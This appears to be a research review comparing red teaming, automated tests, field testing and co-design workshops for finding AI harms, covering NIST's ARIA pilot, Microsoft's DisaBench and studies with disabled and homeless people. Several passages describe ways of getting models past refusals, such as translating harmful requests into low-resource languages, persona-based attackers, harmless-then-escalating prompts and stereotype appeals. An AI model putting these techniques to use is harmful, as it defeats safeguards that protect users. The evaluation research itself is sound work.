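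A small experiment offers a first test of the second of these. Gaikwad put 100 requests from HarmBench to Llama-3.1-8B, a small Meta model from 2024, in English, Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. Gaikwad dropped the 25 copyright requests, which tested ability more than safety because the model could reproduce English song lyrics but couldn't write fluent Yoruba ones. None of the remaining 75 requests got an unsafe answer in English. The other languages got between 5 and 8 unsafe answers each, a total of 35 out of 375 (9.3%). If the true rates were equal, a gap this large would arise by chance about 0.13% of the time.

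The evidence is weaker than that figure suggests. The 375 prompts are 75 requests in five translations, so they aren't independent. Software translated them and may have garbled some requests or removed the slang and local references that matter in real use. A small safety classifier rated the answers. If it wrongly flagged 9% of harmless answers in the five languages and none in English, that error alone would produce the whole difference, and Gaikwad did not check for this. The groups are also small. The 24% rate for Yoruba requests that came with a passage of context is six answers out of 25, and no Yoruba speaker had read them.

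Even if every label is right, the experiment doesn't fully test the argument, because all the harms were already on HarmBench's list. When a model refuses a request in English but grants it in Swahili, that is a known harm in a neglected language, not a kind of harm missing from the list. An automated pipeline also found it once a person had chosen the languages. This fits the view that people extend the list and software searches it. But no affected person wrote a prompt or judged an answer, so the experiment can't show that affected people would have found anything more.

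Statistics can help a little with failures missing from a list. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) builds on the Good–Turing estimate, which divides the number of kinds of failure seen exactly once by the number of observations. If 12 kinds of failure each occurred once in 1,000 sessions, the chance that the next session contains a new kind is about 1.2%. Li and colleagues derive an upper limit on this chance that stays valid even if developers check it after every session and stop testing once it is low enough. The method needs sessions that represent real use, or a known way to correct for the difference. It also needs a rule for deciding which sessions contain a failure. If the rule doesn't count pity towards disabled users as a failure, each pitying answer counts as a success, and the limit falls despite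 the harm.

### How much the instructions matter

Red teamers usually receive a threat model as a set of instructions. Feffer and colleagues reviewed 228 exercises and methods and found that the instructions varied along thirteen dimensions. Some concern the text, such as its length, how specific it is about the harm, and whether it gives examples or defines harm. Others concern the exercise, such as the testers' expertise, time and pay.

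To measure the effect of the instructions' text, the researchers took five real sets of instructions for human testers, from Anthropic, Meta, the Korean university KAIST, the security company Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute. A language model rewrote each set for three domains (physical harm, psychological harm and harm to autonomy) at three levels of specificity, producing 45 sets. For physical harm, the least specific version named only the domain, the next named loss of life, and the most specific also named instructions for making the poison ricin. An attacking model wrote 100 prompts from each set and tried them on five target models, for a total of 22,500 simulated attacks. Another model judged the 20,812 usable results.

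| Property of the instructions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Specificity: low / medium / high | 18.3% / 16.1% / 17.3% |
| Length: short / medium / long | 18.0% / 14.9% / 19.2% |
| Examples: given / not given | 21.7% / 14.4% |
| Definitions of harm: given / not given | 15.1% / 18.7% |

The recovery at high specificity came entirely from psychological harm. In the other two domains, success fell steadily as the instructions became more specific. A model may refuse a request that names ricin but answer a vaguer one, and a narrow target leaves the attacker less to explore. Feffer and colleagues suggest that short instructions leave the attacker free and long ones give it material for disguising the request, while medium-length ones restrict it without helping much. Examples give the attacker a pattern to copy, whereas a formal definition may trigger safety refusals.

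These explanations are tentative. The researchers deliberately varied the domain and specificity, but examples and definitions came with the original texts. Only two of the five texts had examples and only two had definitions, so other features of those texts could account for the apparent effects of examples and definitions. The four properties in the table explained about 6% of the variation in success. The choice of domain mattered more than that suggests, since a typical change of domain shifted the odds of success by a factor of 1.24, compared with 1.31 for a change of target model.

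The larger problem for the comparison with co-design is that the simulations used models as attackers and measured their success rate. A person who reads "psychological harm" may remember something that happened to a relative, which a model can't do. A higher success rate may also only mean that the attackers produced the same failure more often, since the simulations didn't measure whether wording changes the variety of harms found.

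### Would a broad enough instruction do?

If red teams miss the failures that users find because their instructions are too narrow, a simple remedy is to tell them to look for anything harmful. Some evidence supports this. In the simulations, the least specific instructions had the highest overall success rate, although even those named a domain of harm. *Organization Matters* (2025), a qualitative study of red teaming in organisations, found that practitioners already go beyond standard categories, partly because defenders who know the categories prepare for them. In the *DisaBench* project, red teamers' findings indicated that existing lists of harms didn't adequately cover disability. So professional testers can notice harms that are missing from a list, which Gaikwad's argument might not lead one to expect.

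Testers who are free to look anywhere still need ideas about where to look. A model can supply some by imitating different people. *PersonaTeaming* (Deng, Jha and colleagues, 2026) added such personas to an automated attacker that succeeded 15.3% of the time without them. With fixed personas of ordinary users, the success rate was 14.3% for a stay-at-home mother and 13.3% for a yoga instructor. When the software generated personas for each prompt, the rate was 16.0% with users and 22.3% with expert red teamers. But the generated users produced the most varied prompts, with a diversity score of 0.67, compared with 0.59 for the original attacker.

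That score measures how few words the prompts share, not how many kinds of harm they expose. Every prompt also began as a HarmBench request, so the mother persona was only rewording an existing attack. One of her prompts asked for a convincing argument for keeping a gun at home despite legal restrictions. It succeeded, but it reveals little about what goes wrong when real mothers use chatbots. Deng and colleagues also find the personas sometimes stereotypical and far from the full range of lived experience. The experiment is therefore a poor test of whether software can come up with what real users would, though it provides no evidence that software can.

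People bring their own inhibitions to testing. When Deng and colleagues asked 11 professional testers to write personas, ten based one on themselves, and those writing in the first person were more reluctant to push towards harmful content. One said that writing "I" felt too close. An affected user might likewise think of a harm but hold back from producing it, even when given a completely open instruction.

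A broad instruction also does not help testers recognize harm. One practitioner in Alvarado Garcia's study fixed 22 categories in advance, while another read real conversations first and then grouped them into six types. Grouping afterwards can catch unexpected harms, but the researcher still has to recognize them in the conversation. In *DisaBench*, the red teamers noticed that categories were missing, but the project relied on disabled people to identify which answers did harm. It then kept a category only if the harm was visible in a model's answers and meaningful to disabled people. However broad the instruction, this rule would exclude a failure of fit, such as a correct warning that arrives too late, because the harm is not visible in the answer.

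## What happens when one system is tested in several ways?

Almost no one has run a co-design session, a red-teaming exercise and an automated test on the same AI system and compared what each one found. Two projects come fairly close. NIST tested the same chatbots with scripted tests, red teaming and everyday use, but held no co-design sessions. Researchers at Microsoft held workshops with disabled people alongside red teaming, but they pooled the results, so outsiders can't tell which method produced which findings.

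### Three tests of the same chatbots

NIST's project was a pilot called ARIA 0.1, short for Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI. Five organisations submitted seven applications, according to Amironesei, Godil and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*. All of them were chatbots built on language models. NIST would not test them with real private data, so it wrote harmless scenarios to stand in for serious risks. Schwartz, Fiscus and colleagues (2024), in *The NIST Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Pilot Evaluation Plan*, describe the three it used:

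- In TV Spoilers, the application has to discuss a television series without giving away the plot. Spoilers stand in for private or dangerous information.
- In Meal Planner, it has to fit recipes and shopping lists to a person's diet, tastes and allergies. This stands in for systems that work worse for some groups than for others.
- In Pathfinder, it has to give accurate travel advice, even to someone who gets the facts wrong. NIST wanted to explore how confident falsehoods from chatbots arise and how people perceive them.

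An application could fail by releasing something it should withhold or by withholding too much. NIST calls both failures guardrail violations.

Each application went through three levels of testing. The instructions NIST (2025) published in the pilot report show that the levels had little in common beyond the application and the scenario.

Model testing, the automated level, used short scripts. The Pathfinder script had five prompts about a weekend trip from Gaithersburg, Maryland, to Baltimore's Inner Harbor, including one about how the advice would change for a friend in a wheelchair and another about whether any attractions offered sensory days. The TV Spoilers script had three prompts about *Friends*, and the Meal Planner script had eight about hamburgers and hot dogs for the Fourth of July. Model testing covered disabled travellers because whoever wrote the Pathfinder script had thought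 of them.

NIST told the red teamers to "break" the guardrails. They might try to get a recipe that contained an allergen, or driving directions from San Diego to Honolulu. Any adult living in the United States could enrol, and 457 people did, according to *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*. The slides for NIST's *ARIA Red Teamer Orientation* suggested tricks such as fill-in-the-blank prompts and encouraged requests that the rules didn't cover, including ambiguous or culturally specific ones.

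Field testers had a more ordinary task. NIST asked them to imagine they wanted to plan a meal around their own restrictions or preferences, plan a trip, or read about a series without learning how it ends. They chatted until they felt they had the information they needed, then filled in a questionnaire.

Seven annotators assessed 508 dialogues from the pilot. NIST didn't tell them which testing level each dialogue came from, to avoid biasing their judgement. However, Schwartz, Waters and colleagues (2024) concede in *The Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Program Evaluation Design Document* that an attack is often easy to spot.

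ARIA compares red teaming with ordinary use, so it bears on co-design only indirectly. Its field testers brought their own needs to the system, as people do in co-design, but they used finished applications for tasks that NIST had set. Nobody asked them whom such a system might hurt, how they would change it or whether it should exist. The questionnaire had room for comments, but only to explain answers such as whether they would cook the meal or use the application again.

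### Which test found the most risk

Greenberg, Hall and colleagues (2025) calculate risk scores for three of the applications, one for each scenario, in *Branching Out*. The scores are based on 196 sessions and on questionnaires from 51 red teamers and 19 field testers. They run from 0 to 10, and a higher score means that the application was less valid and reliable, or roughly that it did its job less well.

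Every annotation and questionnaire answer becomes a number from 0 to 10. Averaging these numbers for each question, and then across questions, gives one score from the annotators and one from the users. The score for red teaming or field testing is the average of these two. Model testing has no users, so its score comes from the annotators alone. The application's overall score is the highest of its model testing, red teaming and field testing scores.

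| Application | Model testing | Red teaming | Field testing | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pathfinder | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 | 2.88 |
| TV Spoilers | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 | 4.29 |
| Meal Planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 | 6.30 |

A different method determined the overall score each time. A developer who used only the script would have thought the Pathfinder application was almost risk-free. Without the script, they would have missed most of the problems with Meal Planner. This looks like good evidence that no single method is enough.

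The NIST results are much weaker evidence than they appear. NIST warns against comparing the applications with each other because each is a different system doing a different task. It also says that the scores don't account for measurement uncertainty, which makes comparisons between testing levels for a single application doubtful too.

Model testing had the fewest prompts of any level, so one might expect its scores to vary the most, and it produced both the lowest and the highest score in the table. Taking the maximum of three scores makes this variability a bigger problem, because an unreliable level is more likely than a reliable one to produce the maximum.

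The 6.30 for Meal Planner came mostly from two questions. Annotators gave the application 9.00 for not operating as claimed and 7.00 for answers that didn't reflect the request. Greenberg and colleagues note that these scores come from small samples and offer three explanations for the gap between model testing and field testing. Field testers may have overlooked problems that annotators noticed in the scripted dialogues. The application may perform poorly on automated prompts sent one at a time. Or the script may not resemble what people ask when they plan a meal.

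The wording of the script makes the last two explanations quite believable. Two of the eight prompts begin "Actually, this is what I meant", and another is a complaint that there is no cheese in the ingredients. If the application received each prompt as a separate conversation, these three had nothing to refer to, and a confused answer would reveal little about the application. A person at home would have had the earlier messages on the screen.

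### How the scoring affects the result

The levels also averaged different questions. Annotators answered five questions about dialogues from every level: whether the application operated as claimed, whether the answer reflected the request, whether it violated a guardrail, whether the information was out of date, and whether the user seemed dissatisfied. At the other two levels, NIST added further questions for annotators and the users' own ratings. Averaging only the five shared questions gives a different picture:

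| Application | Model testing | Red teaming | Field testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pathfinder | 0.72 | 3.04 | 2.13 |
| TV Spoilers | 2.29 | 3.74 | 2.88 |
| Meal Planner | 6.30 | 3.41 | 2.84 |

Field testing no longer comes first for any of the three applications, and red teaming beats it by 0.6 to 0.9 points in each. This is roughly what one would expect if people cause more failures when they are trying to.

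Field testing came first on TV Spoilers because of the questionnaire. Field testers' ratings came out at 5.00 each for being unhelpful, incomplete and dissatisfying, 1.67 for being inaccurate and 0.00 for revealing spoilers. NIST summarised these ratings by the median, the middle value, which is 5.00. With the mean, which is 3.33, field testing would have scored 3.46 and red teaming would have come first with 3.55. The claim that each method came top once therefore depends on NIST's choice of the median.

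The scores on individual questions are more interesting than the totals. Annotators scored red-teaming dialogues higher than field-testing dialogues for guardrail violations on all three applications (3.87 against 3.42 for Pathfinder, 5.40 against 3.26 for TV Spoilers and 4.24 against 2.50 for Meal Planner). For out-of-date information, field testing scored higher on TV Spoilers (4.11 against 3.59) and Meal Planner (5.12 against 3.35), but not on Pathfinder. People choosing something to watch may well ask about recent series more often than people trying to get spoilers. It's less obvious what an out-of-date recipe would be, so Meal Planner's 5.12, the highest score for out-of-date information, is the hardest to interpret.

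Field testing also scored far higher than red teaming for low-value information, meaning padding that didn't help the user (about 7.4, compared with 4.7). A red team could easily ignore this sort of failure, but the scores probably contain very little information about any one application. The red-teaming score was 4.69 for all three applications, and the field-testing scores were 7.41, 7.42 and 7.42. Three unrelated chatbots are unlikely to produce such similar amounts of padding. Under the design document's rules, annotators answered the question about low-value information only for dialogues in which they had already found a guardrail violation, and the whole category it belongs to has just 65 annotations from two people.

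ARIA gives modest support to the weaker claim, that methods find the same kinds of failure in different proportions. People who attacked the chatbots and people who just used them both encountered guardrail violations, stale information and padding. NIST published averages for each kind of problem but did not list individual failures, so one can't calculate the overlap between the levels or compare it with the overlap between two red teams. According to the design document, NIST plans to release the dialogues, which would let other researchers match individual failures across the levels.

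### What annotators saw and users didn't

Both red teamers and field testers filled in questionnaires, so for each application there are two comparisons between users and annotators, or six altogether. Users gave the lower risk score in five of them:

| Application | Red teaming: annotators | Red teaming: users | Field testing: annotators | Field testing: users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pathfinder | 3.52 | 2.24 | 3.06 | 1.67 |
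| TV Spoilers | 3.75 | 3.34 | 3.58 | 5.00 |
| Meal Planner | 3.74 | 3.05 | 3.56 | 2.03 |

The two groups answered different questions, so the results don't necessarily mean that ordinary users miss a lot. Annotators judged things like whether the dialogue felt unnatural, while field testers said how helpful and complete the information was.

*Draft NIST Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Pilot Evaluation Plan* (Schwartz, Fiscus and colleagues, 2024) had proposed a better measure, the "exposure-perception gap" between the spoilers that field testers received and those they noticed. The closest comparison in the published scores is between annotators' answers about guardrail violations and field testers' answers about whether the application had given them spoilers, unsuitable food or false travel information. For Pathfinder, the scores are almost equal (3.42 from annotators and 3.33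 from field testers). For Meal Planner, field testers reported slightly more trouble than annotators did (2.50 and 3.33). People who know their own allergies and tastes may notice an unsuitable recipe that looks fine to others, but with so few testers and a four-point scale, the difference could easily be chance.

TV Spoilers is the exception, with 3.26 from annotators and 0.00 from users. The typical field tester strongly disagreed that the application had revealed any spoilers, but it may have revealed some that testers didn't recognize. Somebody who hasn't seen a series often can't tell that a remark about a character gives away the ending, whereas the annotators had reference material about the plot. If so, this is a failure that affected users are badly placed to find, like the pulse oximeter's falsely high readings.

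Another possibility is that users did notice the failure but reported it as unhelpful or incomplete answers. Withholding permitted information also counted as a guardrail violation, and an application that avoids spoilers by saying very little would seem unhelpful and incomplete without seeming to spoil anything. That is the pattern in the questionnaire, although a score of 5.00 there only means that the typical answer was in the middle of a seven-point scale. Someone would have to read the dialogues to find out which explanation is right.

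Red teamers may also have undercounted their successes, perhaps because some didn't recognise them. They reported how many attacks they had tried and how many had worked, which gave scores of 1.98 for Pathfinder, 3.13 for TV Spoilers and 1.89 for Meal Planner. The annotators' scores for guardrail violations in red teaming were around twice as high. But the scores could differ even if everyone judged perfectly. If one attack in ten works, the red teamer's success rate is 10%, and the annotator still finds a violation in the dialogue.

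The red teamers' questionnaire asked whether they had produced harmful results "that fell outside the original scenario", and if so, how. This comes close to asking whether people find failures that nobody had listed. Mark Przybocki, who heads NIST's Information Access Division, told GovCIO Media & Research in *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* that red teaming and field testing can help to reveal impacts "that are not known ahead of time". The published scores leave out the questionnaire item. The field testers' questionnaire had no equivalent, so even a full set of answers couldn't show whether red teamers or ordinary users are better at finding unexpected failures. In September 2026 NIST published a manual for planning ARIA-style evaluations, and anyone who uses it could put the question to both groups.

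### Disabled people and red teamers in one project

The Microsoft project *DisaBench*, published in May 2026, comes closer to co-design. Red teamers and disabled contributors first tried out several AI models by hand. The researchers also held five one-hour online workshops with more than 100 disabled people recruited through a disability employee network. Divided equally, the time would have given each person less than three minutes to speak. Recruiting through employers also tends to leave out disabled people without jobs, even though advice about work was one of the harms under study.

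Red teaming found four patterns that existing lists of harm described only in general terms. Models responded with pity, went along with requests that were dangerous for the person asking, encouraged harmful patterns of thought, and gave worse answers once a user mentioned a disability. The researchers write that workshop participants "identified the same patterns from their own use contexts and added others". Taken at face value, this is the most direct statement available about how the two methods overlap, and it suggests that affected users recognised the failures the red teamers had found and knew of others.

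The researchers don't list what the participants added and collected no data on individual contributions. They also don't say whether participants heard about the red teamers' findings before describing their own experiences. If they did, some of the agreement may have come from hearing about them. Disabled people had also taken part in the red teaming, so its findings didn't come only from outside specialists.

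The workshops didn't stick to naming harms either. Participants described four ways of getting a model to misbehave that had worked for them:

- ask from the point of view of an employer or policymaker instead of a disabled person
- present a contested condition such as chronic fatigue as exaggerated
- start harmlessly and escalate
- appeal to a common stereotype, for example about disability and employment

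These are attacks, and professional red teamers routinely use at least the third. The project is therefore poor evidence about co-design and red teaming as separate methods, but it shows that affected users in a workshop can supply attack strategies as well as complaints.

The red teamers and disability experts on the team then sorted the harms into 12 categories and wrote 175 prompts, 94 adversarial and 81 benign, with at least 10 for each category. They gave every prompt to three models, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, xAI's Grok-3 and Microsoft's own Phi-4, and got 525 answers. Four annotators with experience of disability shared the labelling, and two of them judged each answer without knowing which model had written it.

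### What ordinary questions revealed

Benign prompts produced harmful answers 13.9% of the time. A blind person who asks how to cook an egg may be told to touch the hot pan. Someone afraid of leaving the house who asks what could go wrong may get a long list. Neither user is trying to provoke a harmful answer, so a red team that only writes attacks could miss these failures.

The overall harm rate was 17.5% among answers on which both annotators agreed, and 23.6% after another rater settled the disagreements. These figures imply that adversarial prompts drew harmful answers an estimated 21% to 32% of the time, depending on which set of labels the 13.9% comes from. Adversarial prompting therefore increased the rate of harmful answers, but only moderately.

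The researchers also had the annotators rate how harmful each prompt was in itself. These ratings explained only about 1% of the variation in whether the answer did harm. Prompts with the top rating of 5 led to harm 17% of the time, compared with 51% for those rated 3.8. Questions about contested terms for disability, which annotators rated as mild (an average of 1.6), drew harmful answers 18.8% of the time. The likely reason is that developers have trained their models to refuse requests that sound terrible. If so, testers who concentrate on the worst-sounding prompts will spend much of their time where the models are already well defended.

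The 13.9% figure doesn't measure how often AI harms disabled people. The researchers describe it as roughly one in seven first-person disability queries, but they wrote each prompt to target a particular kind of harm, using failures they had already seen. Prompts written this way make a sensible test but not a representative sample of what people ask. Some of the categories are also tiny. Benign prompts about mental health led to harm in half of the cases, but the category has only 12 prompts, including the adversarial ones. One published example of a benign prompt asks whether amputations leave people "less than whole", a question not everyone would consider benign.

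Even with these reservations, the hot pan is a clear example of a failure that an ordinary question can reveal. It remains unknown whether the workshops were necessary to find this failure, because the project had no comparison group of red teamers who wrote benign prompts about disability without having met the participants.

### Who recognised the harm

The researchers ran the same answers through two safety classifiers: OpenAI's moderation tool and a hate-speech detector based on the language model RoBERTa. OpenAI's tool flagged 1% of the answers that the annotators had labelled harmful, and the RoBERTa detector flagged 2%. If these percentages refer to the final total of 124 harmful answers, the tools caught about one and two of them. Neither caught anything outside the stereotyping category.

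An automated test that relied on either tool would have passed almost every harmful answer in the set. This is unsurprising, because one tool detects hate speech and the other detects content such as threats and sexual material, and telling a blind cook to touch a pan is neither. The result is evidence against assuming that a general classifier covers disability. It doesn't show that software can't recognise these harms, because the researchers didn't test a strong language model prompted with the 12 categories and some examples. They deliberately released no automated judge.

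The human judges had difficulties too. They disagreed about 143 of the 525 answers, or 27%. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement between two raters, corrects for the agreement they would reach by luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The agreement score is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The average here was 0.31. Annotators agreed most on physical harm and stereotyping. The score was 0.18 for erasure, which means ignoring a disability where it matters, and 0.09 for pity. People with experience of disability therefore agreed little more than chance would predict about which answers were harmfully pitying, even though pity is a standard example of a harm that outsiders overlook.

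The researchers take this as a sign that disabled people disagree among themselves about what counts as harm. That is probably part of the reason, since each annotator gave the highest ratings to prompts in categories close to their own disability. But kappa can also be low because harmful answers are rare. There were 33 answers to prompts about pity. If two raters agreed that 26 were safe and 1 was harmful, and each rated another 3 as harmful that the other considered safe, they would agree on 82% of the answers, yet kappa would be only 0.15. A small workshop or panel could easily judge such a category differently depending on who attended.

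A fifth person, who had red-teaming expertise but no experience of disability, reviewed the 143 disputed answers and labelled 57 harmful and 86 safe. The researchers report that this adjudicator flagged fewer subtle harms than annotators whose own experience matched the category. They see this as evidence that people with lived experience notice harms that standard evaluation misses.

The numbers don't support that conclusion. An answer reached the adjudicator only if one annotator had labelled it harmful and the other had labelled it safe, so exactly half of the annotators' labels on these answers were "harmful". The adjudicator labelled 40% of the answers harmful. For each of the 86 answers that the adjudicator labelled safe, an annotator with experience of disability had done the same. A fifth disabled annotator might have produced the same split. The adjudicator never judged the 382 answers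 on which the annotators agreed, so nobody knows whether a red teamer would have missed the clear cases of harm. The single adjudicator may also be stricter or more lenient than other red teamers.

All of the researchers served as annotators, and the group had expertise in red teaming and accessibility as well as experience of disability, so the annotators weren't simply affected users. They didn't know which model had produced an answer, but those who had helped write the prompts knew what harm each one was meant to bring out, which could have made them see that harm more often. The team had no Deaf members and relied on workshop participants and published research for that perspective.

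A better test of lived experience would have several people from each background judge all of the same answers. An earlier study, *A Toolbox for Surfacing Health Equity Harms and Biases* (2024), had suitable groups of raters. Physicians, health equity specialists and consumers from many demographic groups rated answers from Google's medical language models Med-PaLM and Med-PaLM 2, and the researchers concluded that evaluations need raters with different backgrounds. But even a large difference between physicians and consumers would only show that they recognise different harms in answers they are given, not which questions either group would have thought to ask.

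## What do affected people find in co-design sessions?

Affected users have raised all four kinds of failure in workshops and similar studies, but which ones they raise depends heavily on what the organisers show them. People who try out a chatbot mostly report bad answers. People who learn how a model scores them or their clients talk about the data behind the score, what staff do with it and whether anyone should be scoring people at all. Much of this evidence comes from focus groups, one-to-one sessions and surveys, which are similar to co-design workshops.

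### Bad answers that few people called offensive

Gadiraju, Kane and colleagues held 19 online focus groups with 56 disabled adults for *I wouldn't say offensive but* (2023). The groups usually had three participants, each paid $450 for about three hours. The researchers wrote six opening prompts for a chatbot, such as a request for a story about a person with disabilities completing a task, and avoided wording meant to elicit offensive answers. A moderator typed the first prompt and asked the group about the chatbot's reply. The participants then took turns leading the conversation with follow-up questions and their own variations.

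Participants objected that the disabled characters in the chatbot's stories had no will of their own and were always waiting for somebody to rescue or fix them. In one story, a man in a wheelchair couldn't cross the street because there was no ramp, until a little girl came and carried him. In another, a man with no legs became a successful comedian and bought two new legs. When the prompt didn't name a disability, the chatbot mentioned wheelchairs more often than anything else. When a group asked about invisible disabilities, it told them about a girl with no arms or legs.

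Participants rarely called the answers offensive or toxic. A typical comment was "I'm not offended by it, I just don't think it's constructive". In a follow-up survey, they proposed 33 other terms for judging the answers, including "dehumanizing" and "violation of autonomy". An automated test that checked only for toxic language would probably have passed most of these answers.

Anyone could have produced these failures in the chatbot's output by typing an ordinary request. The participants mainly contributed by recognising what was wrong, which sometimes took inside knowledge. For example, in one story Tom's friends tell him he can't play basketball because he is in a wheelchair, and participants pointed out that wheelchair basketball is an established sport. But outsiders might have noticed the general pattern. In a pilot, the researchers' own colleagues had already labelled answers as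 stereotypes more often than as toxic or hateful. Nobody gave the same chatbot to a red team, so we don't know how much of the rest a red team would have found.

The moderator may have steered the groups towards finding harm, since she asked after each reply whether it made assumptions or might be offensive. But the participants' low expectations of chatbots made them more lenient. One of them said it was easy to call an answer offensive, "But it's AI, you know?" The researchers didn't analyse the participants' ratings of the answers, so the study doesn't show what share the participants considered harmful. Some of the corrections are debatable. One participant objected to the chatbot treating wheelchairs as assistive technology, although the World Health Organization does the same.

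Image generators also focused on wheelchairs. *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026), which summarises later research, cites a study with the complaint that they "only care to show us the wheelchair". AI may now be able to do some of the work of recognising ableist language. In *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI* (2026), disabled participants agreed as much with GPT-4o's annotations of ableist language as with those of trained members of the disability community. AI did better here than in *Cold, Calculated, and Condescending*, where the models' explanations of ableism came across as judgemental and lacked nuance. However, the newer result covers only annotation, which is easier than thinking of what to ask a chatbot.

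### People the records don't describe

*Algorithmic prioritization systems for homeless services must have human oversight* (Soonavala and Tracey, 2025) reports that jurisdictions across the United States have adopted algorithms to help decide which homeless people get scarce resources. In 2023, Kuo, Shen and colleagues studied one of these systems in *Understanding Frontline Workers’ and Unhoused Individuals’ Perspectives on AI*. The county they studied had used the system for over two years and could house fewer than half of the people who needed housing. The model uses an applicant's administrative records to predict three things for the next 12 months if the person stays homeless: more than four emergency room visits, a mental health hospital stay paid for by Medicaid (public insurance for people on low incomes), and a jail booking. It turns the predictions into a score from 1 to 10,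 and applicants with higher scores are more likely to get housing.

The researchers met 21 people one at a time, for an average of 108 minutes each. Twelve were or had been homeless, five worked for non-profit services and four were county workers who ran the model. The researchers chose individual sessions because they expected that some participants wouldn't speak freely in a group workshop, where homeless people would be in a room with the staff who assess them. They used eight comic strips, each about one stage of the model's development, such as choosing the data. Each strip included a blank panel for the participant's own ideas. The researcher then shared a few anonymous comments from other participants, and only afterwards revealed what the county had done.

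Participants worried that the model would underrate people with few records. One man said he had gone to hospital in pain and left after staff searched him three times. Others said that free clinics don't keep track of patients' records, and that people who have just become homeless may have no records at all. A county worker described someone who used to visit the emergency room every week but stopped because he had moved into a tent. His records made him look healthier even though his health had probably got worse.

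If they are right, this is a failure of service, because the model works worse for people who avoid public services or can't get them. Participants in the Scottish workshops suspected almost the same of hospital admission scores, assuming that patients with little access to resources supply too little data. A statistician might have raised this missing-data problem without a workshop, but would be less likely to know that people walk out of hospitals because staff keep searching them, which helps to identify whose data is missing.

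Turning such a suspicion into a test is harder. Di Campli San Vito and colleagues found that the Scottish participants named harms fairly easily but took a long time to devise measures, which often weren't directly related to the harm. The participants' proposal to compare average scores for poorer and better-off patients has this problem. Suppose 20% of the poorer patients and 10% of the better-off ones will need emergency admission. Accurate scores would average 20% and 10%. A model that gave both groups an average of 15% would pass the check but be wrong about both. An auditor would have to compare each group's scores with its later admissions to find inaccurate scores.

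The Scottish participants asked for more guidance, including a ready-made taxonomy of harms and examples of metrics. This guidance would make their findings more precise, but a workshop that starts from an expert list may miss the harms the list omits, as red teams do.

### What staff do with a score

The way an office uses a score can do harm even when the score is accurate. County workers who disagree with a homeless person's score can run an alternative questionnaire or file a request for priority. But one worker told Kuo's team that workers are "really not supposed to" run the questionnaire. The same worker had struggled to get help for a man who scored only 3, though he had been diagnosed with schizophrenia and had spent two years in abandoned houses. Workers didn't know how the model weighed the records, and this worker said the developers had told the supervisor not to ask.

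Applicants had even less recourse. One woman had first needed housing as a former foster child without family support, and now faced homelessness again because of ill health. She knew her records were out of date, but when she phoned the county to correct them, she couldn't reach anyone. High scores didn't guarantee suitable help either. Another county worker said some people with the top score had gone into programmes with little support, because those had more vacancies, and had traumatic experiences there.

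These failures come from a poor fit between the system and its setting. A tester could feed the model thousands of invented applicants and might well discover that people with few records get low scores, but this wouldn't show that staff feel discouraged from overriding the score or that nobody answers the phone. Finding that out requires observing the office or asking the people who deal with it, which a red team with access only to the model can't do.

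A common objection to findings from co-design is that participants anticipate failures instead of observing them. In the homelessness study, that is true of some findings and not of others:

| What participants said | What they based it on | What could check it |
|---|---|---|
| A man in obvious need scored 3 | A case the worker had handled | An independent assessment of his need |
| Staff feel discouraged from overriding scores | Their own work | The number of overrides, and interviews with more staff |
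| People with the top score got too little support | Cases a worker knew of | Placement records and follow-up interviews |
| People who avoid services get scores that are too low | Experience of avoiding services; the effect on scores is an inference | Scores compared with outreach workers' assessments |
| The three predicted events reflect costs to institutions more than harm to people | The county's design, as the comic strips presented it | The design documents and a study of what happens to people with low scores |

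The first three findings are reports of things that had already happened, which most workshops can't offer, but they come from few witnesses. Kuo and colleagues attribute the complaint about overrides to the county workers in general, but the quotations about overrides, the man who scored 3, and the secrecy all come from the same worker. Anyone who read the county's published technical reports critically could have made the last objection, since the researchers took the contents of the comic strips from those reports.

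Participants suspected that the model missed homeless people who avoid services, and one provider told the researchers to worry about "who's not in the waiting room". These people also had little chance of taking part in the study, because the researchers recruited homeless participants through county workers and service providers.

People who run such systems may see them differently. In *Toward AI Matching Policies in Homeless Services*, 13 policymakers in Los Angeles welcomed the idea of using an AI tool to match people with housing, provided it was well designed and worked alongside human decision-makers. They were discussing a possible tool in a different place from Kuo's participants, so their role may not be why their views differed. But the harms Kuo's participants described mostly arose in daily use, which policymakers rarely see at first hand.

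### Whether the system should exist

According to *Calculated Risks* (Washington, 2026), child welfare agencies in the United States increasingly use predictive risk models to help decide which families to investigate for child abuse or neglect. For *Imagining new futures beyond predictive systems in child welfare* (2022), Stapleton, Lee and colleagues held seven online workshops about these models with 35 people, mostly caseworkers and parents whom an agency had investigated. After a ten-minute explanation of how the models work, participants spent an hour on three questions: what the goals of an ideal system for protecting children would be, what the pros and cons of the models are, and how workers should intervene. They then wrote down ideas for changing the models or the system and combined them into a shared list.

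Of the 32 who answered a survey, 19 disagreed that current models would lead to better outcomes and five agreed. Some of their objections concerned workflow and recourse. Caseworkers feared being blamed if they overruled a score and a child then died. One mother said parents already had to fight the agency and "now you're gonna have to fight this computer system".

The most distinctive objection was that the models evaluate the wrong party. The director of a private agency argued that six open cases in a family's file show that child protection failed to help six times and reveal nothing about the people in the family. Participants suggested using the same data to evaluate agencies, caseworkers and foster homes. Two proposed an algorithm to advise teachers, and others legally required to report suspected abuse, when not to make a report. Others would have given the money to families instead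 of spending it on technology. According to Stapleton and colleagues, the developers of one Pennsylvania county's model had received over $1 million.

Testing a model's predictions could not reveal these objections, because they would apply even to a model that predicted perfectly. They are partly judgements about what the state should do, so they aren't findings in the same sense as a recorded bad answer. Participants also disagreed about these judgements. In one workshop, all four participants were child welfare workers who wanted to abolish the child welfare system, though two of them would have kept the predictive models. Several parents who were very critical of the system wanted to reform it instead.

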